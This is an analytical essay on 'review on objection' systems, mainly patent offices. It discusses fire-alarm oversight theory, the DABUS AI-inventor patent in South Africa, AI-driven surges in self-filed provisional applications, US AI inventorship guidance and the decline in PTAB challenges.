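# Reviewing AI Outputs Only When Someone Objects

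## How review on objection works

Under review on objection, an institution accepts a submission or lets a decision stand by default, and examines its substance only when someone challenges it. Some patent offices work this way, as do app stores, social media platforms, software projects, courts and health insurers to varying degrees. Most of them first give every submission a *formal check*, which confirms that the required fields, fees and documents are present but not that their contents are true or good. A challenge triggers a *substantive review*, which examines whether the submission or decision is correct, lawful, safe or of sufficient quality.

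The idea is much older than computers. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2001) mentions an English practice of issuing patents without examination unless a competitor had filed a "caveat", a request for notice of any application on a given subject. The United States also used this practice in the nineteenth century. Copyright involves almost no examination. If the American copyright office refuses to register a work, the owner can still sue for infringement.

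### From acceptance to challenge

Take an invented case. A company applies for a patent at an office that does only formal checks. The company is the *submitter*, the party whose output the institution accepts unless someone challenges it. A submitter can also be a person or an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code or filing forms, with little step-by-step direction. A clerk sees that the application has a description, an inventor's name and a fee, and enters the patent in the register. Nobody has asked whether the invention is new. (South Africa's office, which grants patents in roughly this manner, has granted one that names an AI as the inventor.)

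Nothing happens for three years, until the company writes to a small manufacturer and demands royalties. The manufacturer finds the same device in an old catalogue and asks a court to revoke the patent. That makes the manufacturer an *objector*, someone who challenges an accepted output and so triggers substantive review. Before the judge examines the catalogue, she has to decide whether the manufacturer has *standing*, the right to have an objection considered. Standing may come from law, as here, or from a platform's rules or a role in a project.

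Submitters can sometimes manipulate standing. At the time of Lemley's essay, American patent owners kept their first letters to competitors deliberately bland, because an open accusation of infringement would have given the recipient standing to sue first.

If the manufacturer wins, the patent is revoked. If it pays the royalty, or never finds the catalogue, the patent stays in the register and looks exactly like a valid one. An outsider can therefore infer little from the lack of a challenge, because the submission may be sound or nobody may have checked it.

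### Why an institution might choose to wait

The best-known defence of waiting for complaints comes from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise executive agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" that lets citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a handbook for legislators and their staff, quotes both definitions and gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol.

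Fire alarms let Congress oversee more activities, and in greater depth, than legislators could alone, because outsiders do the watching and their complaints arrive with much of the analysis done. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that fire alarms also work by deterrence. An official who expects somebody to raise the alarm may behave well without anyone having to raise it. On this view, Congress may be supervising well even when it rarely intervenes.

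Wilhelm and colleagues illustrate the fire alarm with the 2014 scandal over waiting times at some Veterans Health Administration facilities. CNN and the department's inspector general reported on the delays and on patients who had died while on waiting lists, and Congress investigated and passed a law. The alarm directed Congress to a real failure, but only after those patients had died. It also came partly from the inspector general, whose job of auditing and investigating is closer to a patrol than the term "fire alarm" suggests.

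Later theorists worried about who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon summarize Canice Prendergast's work on agencies that hand out benefits, where clients complain about wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants, much as students protest only the grades that are too low. They also describe a model of courts by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec, in which a dissenting judge with extreme views alerts the higher court so often that it stops listening. Their own analysis of elections adds that an alarm must take almost no effort to verify, or its target can dismiss it as fake.

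Deterrence also requires that the overseer have something to take away. Congress sets agencies' budgets and can abolish agencies, but someone who files a single form through a new company may have nothing to lose beyond the fee.

Lemley argued that the US patent office should not examine applications more closely, because most of the extra money would be spent on patents that nobody will ever enforce. Examiners spent an average of eighteen hours on each application, spread over two or three years. Critics who wanted more had a point about quality, since courts found 46% of patents invalid when litigation reached a final judgment on validity. But hardly any patents get that far. At most about 2% were ever involved in a lawsuit, and Lemley guessed that about 5% were either litigated or licensed for royalties. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse by not paying the renewal fees. He therefore considered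 the office "rationally ignorant", meaning that finding out which patents are good would mostly waste money.

Lemley estimated that doubling the eighteen hours would raise the cost of an average original application from $20,000 to $30,000, and he assumed it would cut both applications and issued patents by a tenth. The country would then spend $1.52 billion more a year on obtaining patents. It would save $262 million, a tenth of the $2.62 billion it was spending on litigating and licensing them.

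He admitted that his licensing figures were guesses, so he tried others. If 15% of patents earned royalties, and each license cost more to negotiate, the saving rose to $476 million. If the extra hours caught every patent that a court would have struck down, the saving reached $1.21 billion, still less than the extra examination would cost. He also estimated a maximum of $443 million for "holdup" licensing, where a company pays a small royalty on a bad patent because a lawsuit would cost more. Adding that to his central estimate gives $705 million, less than half the cost of the extra examination.

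This is a strong argument, and I-would-rather-fight objections to the individual numbers do not get far against it.

The drawbacks of leaving patent review to litigation are that it takes years and that others share the cost with the applicant. Among patents that went to a final judgment, the ruling on validity came an average of 8.6 years after issue. Applicants pay for examination, whereas litigation also costs the accused companies and, indirectly, the public. Lemley saw this as partly a benefit, since a company facing a lawsuit will search for evidence far more thoroughly than an examiner with no stake in the result. He still declined to endorse a registration system with no examination, because he thought it may be unwise to shift the burden from applicants to their competitors beyond a certain point. He was more open to a hybrid modelled on Japan's system, in which owners must have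 a patent examined before enforcing it.

Other scholars doubted that the right people would sue. In a 2004 article quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges found that patent economics often create "a grave imbalance of incentives" between the owner and a possible challenger. One source of imbalance is that a company that defeats a patent pays the legal bill alone but frees its rivals from the patent too.

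*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) looks at review from the examiner's side. Examiners still spent an average of eighteen hours on each application, and an examiner without enough time may be unable to find and set out the legal grounds for a refusal. Haste favours the applicant because, as Lemley himself noted, examiners had to give reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing it.

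### When submitting pays, and when objecting does

A small model makes the incentives easier to follow. Let *G* be the submitter's gain if the submission stands, *q* the chance that it is struck down, *L* the penalty in that event and *k* the cost of submitting. Submitting pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > *k*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worthless submission brings in $1,000 if it stands, that objectors defeat one in five, and that losing carries no penalty. The expected gain is $800 before preparation costs. If the submission costs $5,000 to prepare, nobody sensible will make it, even if objectors never succeed, so the institution could lack a working objection process without noticing.

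Now let the cost fall to $120. The same submission has an expected profit of $680. To deter it through objections alone, (1 − *q*) × $1,000 has to come down to $120, which means a *q* of 88%. A penalty could do the job instead, but with *q* still at 20% it would have to be $3,400, and the institution would have to be able to collect it. (Deposits are one way to make sure of collecting, and random audits are a way to raise *q* without waiting for an objector.)

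The objector's calculation is simpler, since objecting is worthwhile when the chance of winning, times the objector's benefit from winning, exceeds the cost of objecting. Imagine a submission that does $1 of harm to each of 1,000 people, where a complaint costs $20 in time and trouble. Even someone certain to win would spend $20 to recover $1, so nobody complains, although the total harm is $1,000 and a single $20 complaint would end it. Cameron and Gordon describe the same problem among voters, who can each leave it to others to monitor politicians.

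So *q* depends on what objectors find worth doing, and on a few other things besides. For an objection to succeed against a bad submission, four conditions have to hold:

1. Someone notices the submission and sees what is wrong with it.
2. That person has standing.
3. That person finds an objection worth its cost.
4. The objection gets a competent review, from someone with the time, knowledge and authority to reach the right answer.

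The chances multiply, so if each condition holds 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, *q* is only 24%. For *q* to reach 88%, each condition would have to hold about 97% of the time. An institution can therefore have a good tribunal and a low *q*, because the cases that should reach the tribunal never do.

Even with enough time, a reviewer can fail to review competently if they must defer to the earlier decision. American courts presumed that issued patents were valid and demanded "clear and convincing evidence" from anyone challenging one, even when the examiner had never seen that evidence. Lemley wanted to scale back this deference, and his argument more or less requires doing so. If the early review is cheap because a later one will be thorough, the later reviewer should not defer to the early one.

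### What changes when writing is cheap

AI lowers *k* and also makes objecting easier. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has collected evidence, up to August 2026, on 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made nearly effortless. Many are submissions: patent applications, academic papers, grant proposals and pull requests. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project. A *maintainer*, a person with authority over the project, accepts or refuses it. Other interactions are objections or can serve as objections, including complaint letters, copyright takedown notices, disputed card payments, challenges to tax authorities and fake tips to whistleblower lines.

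In one entry, AI cut the time to draft a sales email at a California cybersecurity firm from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. Narayanan grades the entries and flags figures that come from vendors or that nobody can trace, which is useful because these include some of the most dramatic numbers. The cases were chosen for their very large savings, so the collection is better evidence of how widespread such savings are than of how large the typical effect is.

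A fall in *k* lets in submissions that were not worth making before. It also makes each submission less informative, because people tended to put in the effort where they were serious. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured this effect on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site released, without warning, a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job post in one click. Workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had.

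The researchers had 5.8 million bids from two job categories over eight months. They scored how closely each letter matched its job post by comparing their words, with extra weight for words rare across the whole collection. Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation better tailored than average was associated with a roughly 17% higher chance of winning the job. Using the tool raised a letter's score by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped people who had previously written generic letters. Workers sent over 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

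Employers adjusted within the first month. The link between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before, but more likely employers discounted all good letters, including those that had taken someone an hour to write.

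Employers adapted by relying more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. Workers with access to the tool may have received slightly more callbacks, but that result is not robust.

Freelancer had the advantage that it could show employers a record of each worker's past jobs. It also capped the number of bids a worker could make in a month, which may be why no flood of applications followed. Its employers chose among bids before accepting one, so they could rely less on letters and more on reputations. An office that accepts whatever passes a formal check makes no such choice, so it has to rely on objectors.

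AI also helps objectors by making complaints cheaper to write. When a complaint costs 50 cents instead of $20, each of the 1,000 people who lost a dollar has reason to complain if the chance of winning is better than even. This may be the best thing AI does for such systems. But one reviewer may then receive up to 1,000 complaints about a single submission, along with complaints from people who have lost nothing and want a rival's work taken down. A reviewer who cannot tell these apart may stop listening to objectors, as the higher court did with its dissenter.

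Making complaints cheaper also doesn't give anyone standing to complain or give reviewers more time. If submissions rise tenfold while reviewers can strike down only as many as before, *q*, the chance that a submission is struck down, falls from 20% to 2%. The expected profit on the $120 submission then rises from $680 to $860.

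## Patents granted without examination in South Africa and Australia

South African patent 2021/03242, for a food container based on fractal geometry, names an AI as its inventor. The Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, which runs the country's patent office, accepted the application in June 2021, and the patent took effect on 28 July, when the acceptance appeared in the official journal. The owner is Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer. The inventor is listed as "DABUS", an AI system he built, with a note that "the invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence". According to Spoor & Fisher, a South African law firm, no patent office had granted such a patent before.

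### What the office checks

In South Africa, a patent applicant files a description of the invention, a form naming the inventor and a declaration, and pays a fee. An applicant who is not the inventor must also prove that they got the right to apply from the inventor. The registrar checks only that these papers are in order (Adams & Adams, *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention*, 2021).

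Under section 36 of the Patents Act, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the registrar must also refuse anything "obviously contrary to well established natural laws", which presumably includes perpetual motion machines. But in practice nobody at the office checks whether inventions are new or obvious. According to Chambers and Partners' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts consider novelty and inventiveness only when somebody sues for infringement or asks for revocation. Getting a patent usually costs $3,500 to $4,000.

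South Africa's lack of substantive examination does not by itself explain why the DABUS patent was granted there, because other offices stopped Thaler's applications at the formal stage. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal team, made this point in IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021), adding that the British and European applications had already passed substantive examination. The European Patent Office refused because an inventor had to be a natural person, and because a machine could neither be Thaler's employee nor transfer a right to him. The British office treated his applications as withdrawn because his statement of inventorship did not identify a person. The American office also refused.

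These offices checked whether the entry in the inventor field could legally be an inventor. British judges disagreed about whether that was the office's job. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss thought the law required applicants only to state who they genuinely believed the inventor to be, and that the office did not need to assess whether they were right. His two colleagues replied that Thaler had stated that no person was the inventor, so the application failed to meet the legal requirements on its face. Thaler lost there in 2021 and in the UK Supreme Court in 2023.

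He won once, two days after the South African grant, when a judge of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system could be an inventor. The full Federal Court reversed that ruling in April 2022, and the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

### Why the registrar accepted DABUS

Some commentators attribute the grant to a mistake, and the file contains some evidence for this. Thaler's side struck out the line in the standard declaration stating that the applicant acquired the right to apply from the inventor. Spoor & Fisher found no other proof of his right to apply and concluded that the registrar should have rejected the application for that reason alone, whatever the law says about AI.

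Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, defend the South African grant. The Patents Act does not define "inventor", and although it refers to the inventor as "him", South African courts interpret statutes according to their purpose. Government policy describes patents as a means of promoting innovation, research and economic growth, and patents on machines' inventions could serve those aims. DABUS has no rights to assign to Thaler, but the Act requires proof of title, which need not be an assignment. The owner of a thing normally owns its fruits, so they argue that the owner of DABUS owns what it invents.

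Thaldar and Naidoo also point out that a dead inventor cannot hold rights either, yet his estate can apply for a patent and must name him as the inventor. The argument is clever, but I think it is too quick.

 A dead inventor held the right while alive and left it to the estate, whereas DABUS never held it at all.

Thaldar and Naidoo's argument has also lost its main support, an Australian ruling that was overturned in 2022. In The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application*, Chijioke Okorie objected that anyone interpreting the law by its purpose should also ask why it requires a named inventor, and that one reason may be to make somebody answerable for the invention. Even a good argument for the grant is not evidence that the registrar had it in mind, and Thaldar and Naidoo themselves call the decision right "whether intentional or not".

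Adams & Adams offer a more mundane explanation. Thaler used the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which an applicant files one international application and then pursues it country by country. South African law gives the treaty's rules priority over the Patents Act. Thaler's international application contained a declaration naming the inventor, and when an application includes one, the treaty's rules forbid the registrar to request further evidence of the inventor's identity unless the registrar reasonably doubts that the declaration is true.

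The remaining requirement was proof that Thaler had the right to apply. Adams & Adams points to an April 2009 directive in which the registrar promised not to ask for this proof if the same applicant had filed both the international application and the earlier one it was based on. Thaler had filed both. The firm concluded that the rules left the registrar "virtually no room" to question the AI inventor, and that Thaler had given others an example to follow.

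Spoor & Fisher disagree, arguing that the declaration identified DABUS but did not show how Thaler had acquired anything from it. They add that a directive cannot waive proof that the Act requires.

The Australian office refused Thaler's application, which came from the same international application as the South African one, so the treaty cannot have obliged every office to accept DABUS. A rule against requesting more evidence also doesn't prevent a registrar from reading the form, which listed a machine as the inventor. The most likely explanation is that staff followed a directive not to ask for proof, and that nobody considered whether a machine could be an inventor.

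### Who can have a patent revoked

South Africa has no procedure for objecting before a patent is granted. After grant, "any person" may apply for revocation "at any time". The grounds include that the invention was old or obvious, that it does not work as described, that the owner had no right to apply, and that the owner made a material false statement in the declaration. A company accused of infringement can use the same grounds in its defence.

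The case goes to a High Court judge sitting as commissioner of patents. If the owner files no response within two months, the patent is revoked automatically, so revoking an abandoned patent may be fairly cheap. A contested case requires lawyers and usually expert witnesses, and Chambers and Partners estimate that winners typically recover only about a third of what they spent.

Companies with a product to sell may still find it worthwhile to challenge a patent in court. Eurolab, a maker of generic cancer drugs, wanted to sell its version of the prostate cancer treatment Xtandi, on which the University of California held a South African patent. Despite "the rather daunting prospect of litigating against a multinational giant" (quoted in Cape Argus, 2025), Eurolab sought an order against threats of infringement proceedings, and its distributors applied to have the patent revoked. They won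 in 2025, when the commissioner found that the university had not acquired the rights of all eight inventors before filing.

The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa, in *The Regents of the University of California & Others v Eurolab* (2026), reversed that decision by two votes to one and ordered the challengers to pay costs. It agreed that an owner must have had the right to apply on the day of filing, but found that a 1986 research agreement had given the university that right. The judgment came on 17 March 2026, twelve days before the patent expired. The challengers did keep their product on the market. The court's *Media Summary of Judgment Delivered in the Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) explains that the judges refused a temporary ban because it could harm patients, while the university stood to lose mainly money.

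The ruling would help anyone who wanted to revoke Thaler's patent. He would have needed a right to apply on the day he filed, and the judges cited his own defeat in the UK Supreme Court for that rule. A challenger must prove that the owner lacked the right, but the patent's inventor entry already supplies much of the evidence. Thaler's best reply would be that the court did not require an assignment and accepted that an applicant can acquire the right by contract or "other legal mechanisms", which he could argue include owning the machine.

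The missing proof of title would not be enough by itself to revoke the patent, even if Spoor & Fisher are right that it should have stopped the application. The Act limits revocation to the grounds it lists, and failure to file that proof isn't among them. The appeal judges also treated the filing requirement as irrelevant to whether the university had the right to apply. A claim of false statement looks difficult too, because Thaler's side struck out the doubtful line instead of signing it.

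Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* (2021) pointed out within months of the grant that any third party could seek revocation of Thaler's patent, but no such case is publicly known. The patent's survival is weak evidence that it is valid, because hardly anyone has a reason to spend money attacking it. A rival container maker might have one if Thaler threatened to sue, but until then a challenger would be paying to settle a question of principle.

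Other owners can also profit from a patent without provoking anyone to object. Some governments reward their nationals for patents granted abroad, whether or not those patents are valid, so an owner can collect the reward without threatening anyone.

### The plan to start examining

South Africa has yet to introduce substantive patent examination, which Adams & Adams described as "in the pipeline" in 2021. The government outlined a new Patents Bill at a workshop in September 2025, and Adams & Adams expected it to reach Parliament in early 2026 (*South Africa Prepares Major Patent and Design Law Reforms*, 2025). In February 2026 Chambers and Partners still described the bill as forthcoming, with public consultation expected during the year.

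The office would begin by examining applications in fields where it has enough examiners. Outsiders could comment on an application before examination and oppose a patent for perhaps six or twelve months after its grant. These procedures may matter as much as the examiners, since they would give objectors a cheaper option than a lawsuit. In fields that the office isn't ready to examine, the review of patents would presumably still depend on someone objecting.

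### Australia's innovation patent

Australia examines standard patents before granting them, but for twenty years it also offered an "innovation patent", which it granted after only a formal check. The scheme opened in May 2001. Within weeks John Keogh, a Melbourne patent attorney, had used it to patent the wheel, which he called a "circular transportation facilitation device". He wanted to show that the patent office would grant almost anything.

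He was right about the grant, but he could not have sued a bicycle maker, because the owner of an innovation patent had to have it examined and certified before enforcing it. A competitor could also request the examination. This resembles the hybrid that Lemley was open to, and it protected the public better than South Africa's system, where an owner can normally sue nine months after the grant without any examination. An unexamined innovation patent could still worry competitors, who had to guess whether it would survive examination. Australia closed the scheme to new inventions in August 2021, and the last of these patents will expire by August 2029.

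### A surge in provisional applications

Australia still accepts provisional applications without examining them. A provisional application secures a priority date for an invention while the applicant decides whether to seek a patent. It gives no right to stop anyone from using the invention, so an objector has nothing to challenge yet. An applicant who wants a patent must normally file a full application within twelve months, and the patent office examines that application.

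Mark Summerfield, an Australian patent attorney, counted these filings in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated 'Slopplications'?* (2025). His figures cover January to October of each year:

| Provisional applications | 2020–2024 average | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed by the applicants themselves | 934 | 993 | 2,563 |
| Filed through a patent attorney | 2,496 | 2,456 | 2,416 |

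Applicants had not filed more provisional applications themselves than through attorneys in any year back to 1995, when his data begin. Most of the self-filers were new or had not filed since 2010. One individual filed 48 applications, and the most prolific individuals tended to cover a mix of unrelated subjects, often including AI and quantum technology.

Summerfield infers that AI caused the surge. He could think of no other plausible explanation for such a jump after years of stable numbers, but he had not found a published application from the past year that looked AI-written. Provisionals themselves are not open to inspection at this stage. The timing and the number of newcomers fit his explanation, and IP Australia's *Chapter 2* similarly attributes the rise partly to greater use of digital tools. This evidence does not show whether people are using AI only to describe their own inventions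 or also to produce them.

Later figures confirm the surge. Provisional applications rose 58%, from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025, according to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation*. Mondaq's *IP Australia 2026 Intellectual Property Report* says the share of provisional applicants without an attorney rose from 27% to 52% over the same period. Summerfield's full-year count, in Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026), shows a 193% increase in largely self-filed provisionals. The year's biggest filer was a company registered on 12 December, which submitted 158 applications that month, all naming the same human inventor. At A$100 each, they would have cost A$15,800.

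Most of these applications may never reach an examiner. When Summerfield studied self-filed provisionals in 2017, over 90% had led to no further action. If 90% stop again, the 2,563 applications will produce about 256 full ones, compared with 93 from an average year. That increase would be small for an office that receives about 30,000 standard applications annually. But the 2017 figure dates from when full applications were much harder to write. If half the applicants went ahead, examiners would receive nearly 1,300. Applicants who filed in December 2025 have until December 2026 to decide, so the actual proportion is not yet known.

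Self-filed provisional patent applications have risen similarly in South Africa, from a smaller base. Davies (2026) reports in *The Rise Of The DIY Patent* that they held steady for years at 40 to 50 a month, then reached 153 in September 2025 and 205 in January 2026. He too infers that AI is responsible, partly from elaborate titles such as "AI-Powered Holistic Bereavement Support and Insurance Claims Integration Platform".

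The consequences could be worse in South Africa, where no examiner reviews the application at the next stage. For now, the main obstacle is a rule that a patent attorney must sign the full application. Davies, whose firm sells that service, presents the rule as a difficulty for inventors. The rule also keeps the cost of a South African patent in the thousands of dollars, even if AI can write the application cheaply.

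## United States patents: unchecked inventor names and fewer challenges

Unlike South Africa's office, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines whether an invention is new and non-obvious. But its examiners generally presume that the named inventors are the true ones, so a false name will stand unless somebody challenges the patent.

### The November 2025 guidance

The presumption appears in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a short notice to examiners. The notice follows a 2022 appeals court ruling against Stephen Thaler, the owner of DABUS, that only human beings can be inventors. It tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor and to regard AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

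An inventor must have "conceived" the invention, which means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a specific solution, not just "a general goal or research plan". The inventor must have known every claimed feature clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research.

The notice withdraws guidance from February 2024 that adopted the courts' test for whether several people are joint inventors. Among other things, the test requires each person to have made a significant contribution. The USPTO now reasons that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, which means the test does not apply when only one human was involved.

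The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) call the change a "point of emphasis", because both documents interpret the same court decisions and the new leadership mainly wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. As written, though, the new version may be stricter for someone who works alone with an AI. That person must now have had the complete idea, whereas a significant contribution could be enough under the old guidance. Since examiners presume that the inventor is named correctly, the difference will matter mostly in court.

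### If an AI conceives the invention

Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer needs a seal that won't leak at high temperatures but has no idea how to make one, so she asks an AI agent. The agent runs simulations and returns a design for a ring with an unusual spiral groove, including its dimensions. She builds the ring, it works, and she signs the patent application as sole inventor.

She probably isn't an inventor. Before the agent answered, she had a goal but no solution, and no other person had a solution either. She could argue that she conceived the seal when she understood and tested the design, since the guidance calls AI systems tools even when they "generate ideas". But an engineer who received the same drawing from a colleague would not become its inventor by understanding it. A court would have to decide, and the guidance does not bind courts.

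On the day of filing, the only people who know how the invention was made are the engineer, perhaps a few colleagues, and the patent attorney if she has told him. They all either want the patent or earn a fee for obtaining it. The company that runs the AI may hold a record of the session, but one that no human has read. A wilfully false declaration is a crime, but the engineer may sincerely believe that she is the inventor.

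The examiner sees a human name and starts searching for earlier seals. If the applicant had named the AI agent as the inventor, the examiner would have rejected the application. The check therefore catches applicants who credit an AI, as Thaler did, but misses those who list themselves as the inventor of something an AI invented.

After the grant, rival pump makers can read the patent, which shows the groove and her name but not how she arrived at the design. A rival that wanted to sell the same seal would gain from getting the patent struck down, but it has no reason to suspect anything and no right to see the company's files. A colleague might know but have nothing to gain by speaking up, unless he thinks he was the inventor. Someone buying the pump company might ask about AI use and negotiate a lower price, but after the purchase the buyer would not want anyone else to ask.

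An incorrect inventor name is much more likely to be discovered if the company sues a rival for infringement. The rival's lawyers can demand the AI records and question the engineer under oath, and their client may owe damages if they find nothing. Rich and Borella expect challengers to examine whether the human had the complete idea or only a goal that the AI met. A court could then hold the patent invalid, or unenforceable if the engineer had deliberately misrepresented the inventorship. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*, a law firm's advice to litigators, adds that opponents may accuse a patent owner of hiding earlier inventions that an AI tool had found.

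Rich and Borella advise applicants to write down their own ideas before using AI and to keep their prompts and the responses. This is good advice for someone who did conceive the invention. The pump company, however, has a reason not to keep these records, because they would help its opponent. The challenger has the burden of proof, so missing records favour the patent owner, although destroying them once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties. Even a rival that finds the evidence may settle for a cheap licence, which would leave the patent in force against everyone else.

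### Routes for challenging a patent

Most challenges inside the USPTO have gone to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal of specialist judges. In an *inter partes review*, the Board considers whether earlier patents or printed publications show that an invention was old or obvious. In a *post-grant review*, it can consider nearly any ground of invalidity, but only if the challenger acts within nine months of the grant. A challenger can also request an *ex parte reexamination*, in which an examiner looks at the patent again and the challenger has little further role.

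A Board trial is expensive for both sides. In a 2023 survey of lawyers, the median cost in electrical and computer cases was $350,000 through the hearing and $500,000 through an appeal. The petition alone accounted for $150,000. These figures come from *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB*, a presentation by the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patent rights.

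| Route | Who may use it | Grounds | Deadline | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inter partes review | Anyone but the owner | Old or obvious, as shown by patents or printed publications | Opens nine months after grant; a company that the owner sues has one year from receiving the complaint | About $350,000 through the hearing |
| Post-grant review | Anyone but the owner | Nearly any ground of invalidity | Nine months after grant | Similar to inter partes review |
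| Ex parte reexamination | Anyone | Patents and printed publications | Any time while the patent is enforceable | Far less, since there is no trial |
| Defence in an infringement suit | The accused company, which can also sue first if there is a real dispute | Any ground of invalidity, and misconduct in obtaining the patent | During the suit | Often millions of dollars if the case reaches trial |
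| Suit to correct inventorship | Someone with a concrete stake, usually an omitted inventor | Wrong or missing names | None fixed, but a long delay can count against the claimant | That of a federal lawsuit |

Someone who knew about the engineer and her AI agent could use inter partes review or reexamination to argue that the spiral groove was old, but not that she didn't invent it. Post-grant review might allow that second argument, because the guidance tells examiners to reject AI inventors partly under the section of the law that defines what is patentable, and the Board accepts other challenges under that section. But Rich and Borella think the USPTO is unlikely to consider inventorship in post-grant review. The nine-month deadline also often passes before the patent's owner has threatened anyone. Challengers filed just 72 petitions for post-grant review in the year to September 2025.

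A court can consider who invented something in a suit to correct inventorship, but the purpose of that suit is to put the right names on the patent. The engineer's colleague could bring one if he had thought of the groove himself, though he would be seeking a share of the patent rather than trying to invalidate it. If no human conceived the seal, the court has no correct name to add. The only dependable route left is an infringement suit, where the accused company must prove invalidity by "clear and convincing" evidence. At the Board, it would only need to show that the patent was more likely invalid than not.

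More people can challenge a patent than can appeal the result. A challenger that loses a Board trial can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, only if it can show concrete harm. In 2014 that court dismissed an appeal by Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that had used an earlier USPTO procedure to challenge a stem cell patent, because the group had done nothing that the patent's owner could sue it for. Someone who requests a reexamination cannot appeal its outcome.

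The law also makes the USPTO's decision whether to begin a Board trial final. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), a November 2025 Federal Circuit ruling in a case brought by Motorola Solutions suggests that courts may not supervise the USPTO director's discretion over these decisions. Unified Patents files challenges itself and has an interest in the subject.

### How inter partes review shrank

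Challengers filed 1,250 petitions for inter partes review in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, according to Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later*. They filed 1,361 in fiscal 2025, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025), but only 355 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The institution rate, the share of decided petitions for which the USPTO began a trial, fell from 68% in fiscal 2024 to 50% in fiscal 2025 and 38% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. These rates include the much smaller number of post-grant reviews. The 2026 figures come from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026).

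The USPTO had changed its policy. The law forbids the director to begin a review unless the petition is strong enough, but the director may still refuse one that is, which is called a discretionary denial. RPX, a company that tracks patent disputes, describes the change in *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026). In February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials. In March she began deciding them herself, using a longer list of factors. One was "settled expectations", which protects patents that have been in force for some time. The institution rate fell from 68% in the first calendar quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 23% in the third.

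In October, Stewart's successor, John Squires, took over the decisions on the merits as well, usually without giving written reasons. By the end of the year, he had decided 196 petitions under this arrangement and begun trials for 27 of them. The overall rate for that quarter was higher, at 41%, because panels of judges were still deciding petitions that Stewart had passed to them.

The official figures suggest that weaker petitions did not cause the lower rate. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the director refused 407 of 681 petitions on discretionary grounds. Of the 416 decided on the merits or other considerations, 314 (75%) went to trial, compared with 66% of those the Board decided in fiscal 2025. The director may have refused some weak petitions on discretionary grounds, but a challenger with a strong petition could no longer count on a hearing.

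This makes a petition a worse investment. If each petition costs $150,000 and the institution rate is 68%, challengers spend an average of about $221,000 on petitions alone for every trial they obtain. At 38%, they spend about $395,000. RPX counted 194 petitions of both types in the last quarter of 2025, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Its *AIA Review Petitions Plummeted in Q4 Following Changes Limiting IPR* (2026) identifies the USPTO's changes as the likely cause.

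Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* links the drop partly to a decline in nuisance suits, which would give fewer companies a reason to challenge patents. But Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* reports that companies filed more patent suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. Attorneys tied that increase to the same policies, and neither explanation involves AI.

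Demand for challenges also seems to have persisted, because many challengers turned to reexamination. Manatt, using RPX's data, reports 254 reexamination requests in the first quarter of 2026 and 315 in the second, up 189% and 160% from the same quarters of 2025. Together, that is about 360 more requests than in the first half of 2025. Challengers filed roughly 174 inter partes petitions in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of about 680 per half-year in fiscal 2025. The increase in reexamination requests therefore equals about 70% of the drop in petitions.

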